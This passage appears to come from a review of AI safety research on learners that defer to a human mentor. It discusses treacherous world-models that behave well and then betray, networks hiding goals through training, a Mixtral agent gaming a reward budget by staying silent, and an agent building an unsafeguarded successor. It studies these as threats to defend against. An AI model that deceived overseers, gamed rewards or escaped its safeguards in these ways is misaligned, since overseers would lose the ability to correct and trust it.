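Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which the demonstrator arranges restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. For each request, she sends a colleague four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" on each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrator-models. A client quits if another set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the correct set does, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time they don't get one.

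With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. On average, a client needs a restaurant on three steps in eight, so the imitator asked in about 4% of the cases where there was a decision to make. In one run, it was still cautious after 1,000 steps. The leading model gave a certain combination of features for the second client a probability of 0.22, but the imitator chose that combination with a probability of only 0.11, because a top model with about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight gave it that lower probability.

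The theorem on querying is far too loose to explain this performance. There are 17 possible actions (including doing nothing). With a uniform prior, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum could never have exceeded 32,768 because no probability is greater than 1. The bound on bad events is just as uninformative here, because over the whole run it falls below 100% only if p has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee about the top models is informative, since it puts the chance of ever losing the true model at about five in a billion.

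The problem was also easy, because the true demonstrator was on the list and a poor recommendation did not change which requests came next unless a client quit. The experiment therefore shows that the imitator can learn from few queries, but hardly tests it in settings where one error affects everything that follows.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2021), presented an early version of the paper on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which started a long debate. *Inner alignment* is the problem of ensuring that a model found by a learning process does not have aims of its own. A predictor that considers a very broad class of programs may give weight to one that simulates an intelligent being. That being could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, which would keep the program's weight high, and then make one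 false prediction at a moment when acting on it would give the being power. Participants in the debate called such models treacherous.

The imitator's defence is that an honest top model would disagree at that moment and trigger a query. Koen Holtman tested this with a story about a demonstrator who keeps a hammer ready to smash the agent if it misbehaves. The agent has 10¹⁰ equally weighted models, and all but one are treacherous. The treacherous models predict good behaviour until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict the action that kills him. At α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 models count as top models, and the honest one is probably not among them, so the agent kills him. At any α below 10⁻¹⁰, every model is a top model, and the agent asks instead. This fits the theorem, which gives no guarantee when α is greater than w.

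A small enough α therefore protects the demonstrator, but the learner might then need an impossible number of queries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are 10 equally likely models and 10 decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On nine of the decisions, a single bad model disagrees with all the others, a different one each time. On the tenth, all nine bad models recommend the same catastrophe, and only the true model disagrees. The learner can't tell the tenth decision from the other nine, so it can't trust the majority and may have to ask every time. With N such models it may need N queries, which is 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a model of a real person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

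Cohen agreed that the worst case could require at least this many queries, and that the proven bound was worse, but found the case "pretty preposterous" in practice. Cohen expected most wrong models to fail early and at the same time. If the learner first saw a paragraph of text, at least half the models with more weight than the truth would have predicted something else. As long as each query halves the number of competing models, 30 queries are enough to rule out a billion. Eventually, only models that could predict correctly would remain, and the number of further queries would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the honest models' weight.

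Cohen expected that ratio to be small. A treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to betray, so a model that computes only the first should be simpler. Many treacherous models would also betray at the same important moments, so a single query would expose them all.

Christiano doubted both points. A program that generates another program can be shorter than the program it generates, so the shortest program that predicts well might be a treacherous one. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the honest version needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. A prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit would then give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the weight of the honest one. He also argued that if many treacherous models choose the same moment, the learner will probably ask for help then,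 so a competent model would choose a moment that fewer others choose. Cohen answered that spreading out would help treacherous models as a group, by using up the demonstrator's time, but that no single model would gain from doing so. Neither argument is a proof, and Cohen conceded that formalising the optimistic one might amount to adding it as an assumption.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had published related work on agents that delegate to an adviser, proposed a different rule. In its simplest version, there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every model is certain what the demonstrator will do. Kosoy assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the treacherous models together have at most ε. The learner starts by discarding every model with a weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict each action. It takes an action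 if that action's total is more than ε above the other's, or if no surviving model predicts the other action. Otherwise, it asks for help.

Treacherous models cannot reverse a lead of more than ε, so the learner does what it would have done without them, which Kosoy assumed is safe. When it asks, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. Each later query removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ, so the learner needs at most about ε/δ more queries. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a hundred thousand, the total is about 10 + 100 = 110, whereas enumeration might need nearly 100,000. The learner needs fewer queries because it tolerates mistakes by harmless models, much as Sayedi and colleagues reduced abstentions by permitting a few errors.

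Christiano accepted that this settled the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans, but still had three doubts. The ratio ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Efficient learning algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running many could multiply the computation needed by the same ratio. And waiting for a human may not be safe if every well-behaved AI system stops to ask at once.

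The second doubt matters most for neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the differences between real training and Bayesian updating. Ordinary training finds one model that is easy to reach, rather than a ranked list of models that includes the true one. Training several networks and comparing them is an obvious substitute, but Vlad Mikulik warned that they might all make the same mistakes. Cohen agreed, and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

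### Is ordinary imitation dangerous?

The 2022 imitator asks for help because some of its models might be treacherous. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even advanced imitators without this safeguard would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that gained control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator towards imitating well.

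Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, made by Christiano in 2016, describes where a treacherous model might come from. Intelligent beings in a simulated universe guess that somebody is using their universe to make predictions. They broadcast data from randomly chosen worlds in which a false prediction would be useful to them, and by luck they broadcast ours. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis without the beings, in which the data come directly from one of those worlds, is simpler and fits the data equally well. This reply supports Cohen's side of the argument about the 100 bits, though it rests on an informal comparison of program lengths that nobody can calculate.

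In 2019, Hubinger and others had described another route, in which a neural network might develop a goal, imitate humans during training so that training doesn't change the goal, and pursue it after deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator's training doesn't require it to represent itself as part of a world that lasts beyond the next update to its parameters. They also argue that during training, the goal-seeking part would only approve the output of the part that imitates humans. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should gradually remove the goal-seeking part. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

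Their conclusion covers only pure imitators, and they want regulators to treat these differently from agents that plan over the long term. Leading language models are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train them first to imitate and then by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitator. The paper shows that this penalty can fail when the imitator is Bayesian, and proposes relying on an imitator that asks for help, like the one from 2022.

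Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the argument about extinction on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and critics responded. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators were probably safe but thought the main argument was weak. He said that people have never taken total control because they couldn't, and that there are no data on what they would do if they could. He thought imitators were safe because they are unlikely to become that powerful. Grilo replied that few people would want, say, $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, and that a good imitator would share their restraint. Barnett expected at least a tenth of people to want it.

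Barnett's objection is serious for an ordinary imitator, which has to guess what a person would do with powers nobody has had. The 2022 imitator would ask the demonstrator for help if its top models disagreed about this. But asking doesn't make the imitator safe if the person who answers is dangerous. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, and an AI could imitate them. The theorem on unlikely events doesn't protect against this, because it limits only events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been acting instead.

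## 2024 to 2026: avoiding irreversible mistakes while asking less and less

The agents of 2020 and 2022 decide when to ask for help by comparing a vast number of models, one of which must be true. Nobody can do that computation for a realistic set of models. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead proposed checking whether the current situation resembles one the mentor has already dealt with, which takes less computation.

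In each round, their learner sees an input and either picks an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. The learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. If the risk is 0.1% per round, the average payoff is 99.9%, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 5,000 rounds is less than 1%.

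Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as T grows. Most work on online learning requires only that the average loss per round approach zero, which permits any number of disasters as long as they become rare. The learner in Plaut and colleagues' setting also never sees its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. The payoffs are hidden because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

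### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that advice carries over to similar situations. If the learner takes the mentor's action for one input and applies it to a second, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for the second input by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the mentor knows which. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The agent can't use advice about one section to work out which action is safe in another.

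A learner that makes 1,000 queries learns about at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it takes the risky action in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. For longer runs, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in that case, any learner whose query rate approaches zero has a worst-case regret approaching 1, so in general a learner must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

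### When the mentor is predictable enough

The learner can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of policies that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the *Littlestone dimension*, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time. Another is the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which for policies with two actions is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions.

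Policies of the form "act if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off selects the lower of two readings without the higher. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing a reading in the middle of the range where the cut-off might lie and then make the learner's prediction wrong. For classes like this, Plaut and colleagues limit the adversary to *smoothed* inputs. The adversary chooses a probability distribution instead of an exact input, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a region covering 1% of the range can have at most a 10% probability.

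With either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs, the following algorithm works.

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give them equal weights.
2. In each round, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and note the action it proposes.
3. Look for a sufficiently similar input on which the learner asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is none, query the mentor.
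4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. In a few randomly chosen rounds, query the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees.

The weighting comes from Hedge, a standard algorithm that Freund and Schapire published in 1997, and it limits how many mistakes the learner makes. The similarity check limits how bad each mistake can be. Together they bring the regret and the query rate towards zero as T grows. The learner needs T in advance because it applies a stricter standard of similarity on longer runs, where it makes more queries in total but fewer per round.

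The learner still makes mistakes, which KWIK would not allow. Plaut and colleagues also considered a world where any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, so the learner must make no mistakes. They showed that no learner can do this while asking less and less, even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs.

### Earning reward without a reset

An agent must usually earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to reward in Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible, the agent never restarts, and there may be infinitely many states. Vanessa Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state.

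They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent whose first action traps it can still count as asymptotically optimal, but under this comparison its regret can be as high as T − 1.

The algorithm barely changes. Because it never uses payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that describe where an action leads. If its total regret for catastrophe is at most R, the agent is unlikely to end up in much worse states than the mentor would. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the total reward lost is at most (T + 1)R. As R approaches zero, so does the average loss per step.

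This can take a very long time. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the bounds on lost reward and on queries over T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows about 32,000 queries in a million steps when n is 1, and about 534,000 when n is 10. For the bound on the query rate to fall to 1%, the run must last 10⁸ steps when n is 1 and 10⁴⁴ when n is 10. An initial set of demonstrations could help, since the agent would not have to cover the whole state space by asking.

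The agent must also judge perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of similarity has to put them far apart. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem, so this approach replaces the difficulty of Bayesian inference with another. The mentor's policy must still be in the class.

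### Staying close to an imitator

To outperform its mentor, an agent needs more freedom than these learners have. Language model developers often allow some freedom but penalise the agent for departing from an imitator's predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why this can fail.

The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*. It is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the agent's probability for the action divided by the imitator's. If the imitator gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that is certain to take it incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the human would never take that action, the agent's divergence from the human is infinite. But a Bayesian imitator in a new situation doesn't know enough to rule the action out, so the penalty for taking it is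 modest.

The proof relies on models much like the doom models of 2020. For every model of the human, the imitator's class contains another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the event and the switch take 20 extra bits to describe, the switching models keep about a millionth of the weight. Following the plan then adds only about 14 nats in total to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the plan lasts.

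Training the imitator on more human behaviour hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent built on the model played a teacher, and the unmodified model played a student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learnt to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few silent replies used most of the budget, and staying silent after that used little more. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit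 in more rewards.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment shows an agent exploiting simple behaviour that its imitator had not ruled out, but it doesn't show that plans for earning the most reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

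They fix this by measuring the policy's divergence from the 2022 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it. As long as the true model of the human is among the top models, that probability is never higher than the human's own. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, and any finite limit on the divergence rules out actions the human would never take.

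When no policy fits the budget, the agent should ask for help. Nobody has tested this, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained networks might serve as the top models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

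In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler way to make a reward-seeking agent cautious. Their Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected reward averaged over all its world-models, instead of searching for the worst of its top models. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the world-models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of real rewards, the agent expects similar rewards to continue, so trying something new could gain it only a little but lose it a great deal.

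At each step, the agent calculates the value of its best plan, on a scale where receiving −L forever is worth −L. It then hands over control in two cases:

- If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Here γ is the discount factor, so if γ is 0.99, each step's reward counts 99% as much as the one before.

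Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns probability P to receiving −999 forever from now on. Otherwise, the best it can get is 1 forever. Its value is therefore at most (1 − P) − 999P, or 1 − 1,000P. This is −1 when P is 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the agent to bring in a mentor.

The random handovers let the agent learn strategies that only its mentors know. They grow longer because a good strategy may take time to pay off. With γ at 0.99, a handover around the millionth step lasts 230 steps and the agent acts alone for only about 99 steps between handovers, so mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. Around the trillionth step, they are in charge about 4% of the time.

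Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The expected number of steps, out of the first T, on which it trails by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The 2020 result covered a single mentor and gave no rate. But the constants are so large that, with L at 999, γ at 0.99, one mentor and a prior weight of one in a million for the true environment, the explicit bound behind the new rate is uninformative until about 2 × 10²³ steps.

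### What safety costs

The safety result, like the precedent theorem of 2020, concerns events that have not happened before. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide, for any history, whether event E has just occurred. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E or L, the agent's own policy never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Only a mentor can.

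This works because the agent's class of models includes doom models, in which the reward is −L forever once E occurs. The simpler E is, the more weight these models have. If L is large enough, they bring the value to −1 or below for any history in which E has just happened. The agent is in control only when its best action is worth more than −1, so that action cannot be one that completes E. If a mentor causes E, the agent hands over control at once, and a mentor can then shut it down.

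The 2020 theorem had a small probability of failure, which depended on the true environment's prior weight. This theorem has no failure probability and does not depend on that weight. It also gives some protection against repeats, because the L needed for the nth occurrence is about n log²(n + 1) times the minimum needed for the first. With an L 1,000 times that minimum, the agent's own policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. As before, though, the guarantee covers only the action that completes the event, not earlier actions that made it inevitable.

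Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L that the designers need. A larger L also makes the agent defer more. The expected number of safety deferrals over its whole lifetime is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the true environment's prior weight. With γ at 0.99 and w at one in a million, the figures are:

| L | Chance of permanent −L that is sure to bring in a mentor | Largest K(E) + C covered | Limit on expected safety deferrals |
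|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 in 500 | 9 bits | 1.4 million |
| 2²⁰ | about 1 in 500,000 | 20 bits | 1.4 billion |
| 2³⁰ | about 1 in 500 million | 30 bits | 1.5 trillion |

This agent is closer to KWIK than the agents of 2020 and 2022 because its deferrals have a finite limit. However, that limit holds only on average, and the random handovers never stop.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent exactly, and that versions defending only against quickly recognisable events would still be very slow. The agent avoids even harmless novelty, so only experiments can show whether some value of L makes it both safe and useful. The mentors must also avoid catastrophe in situations they inherit from the agent or from each other. The coin-flipping example from 2020 showed that this is harder than staying safe when acting alone.

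The agent might also build a successor that lacks the safeguard, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop it. If a short program could recognise when the agent was building such a successor, a large enough L would prevent the agent from completing one. But a successor might be hard to distinguish from ordinary software, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem to future work.

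### Abstention in current language models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from a firm that tests AI models, measures how often language models guess instead of abstaining. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, still guessed often. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the rest. Even a rate of 4% falls short of a KWIK guarantee because it is an average over one set of questions, whereas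 KWIK limits the chance of even one wrong answer on any sequence of inputs. KWIK also limits abstentions, while a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.
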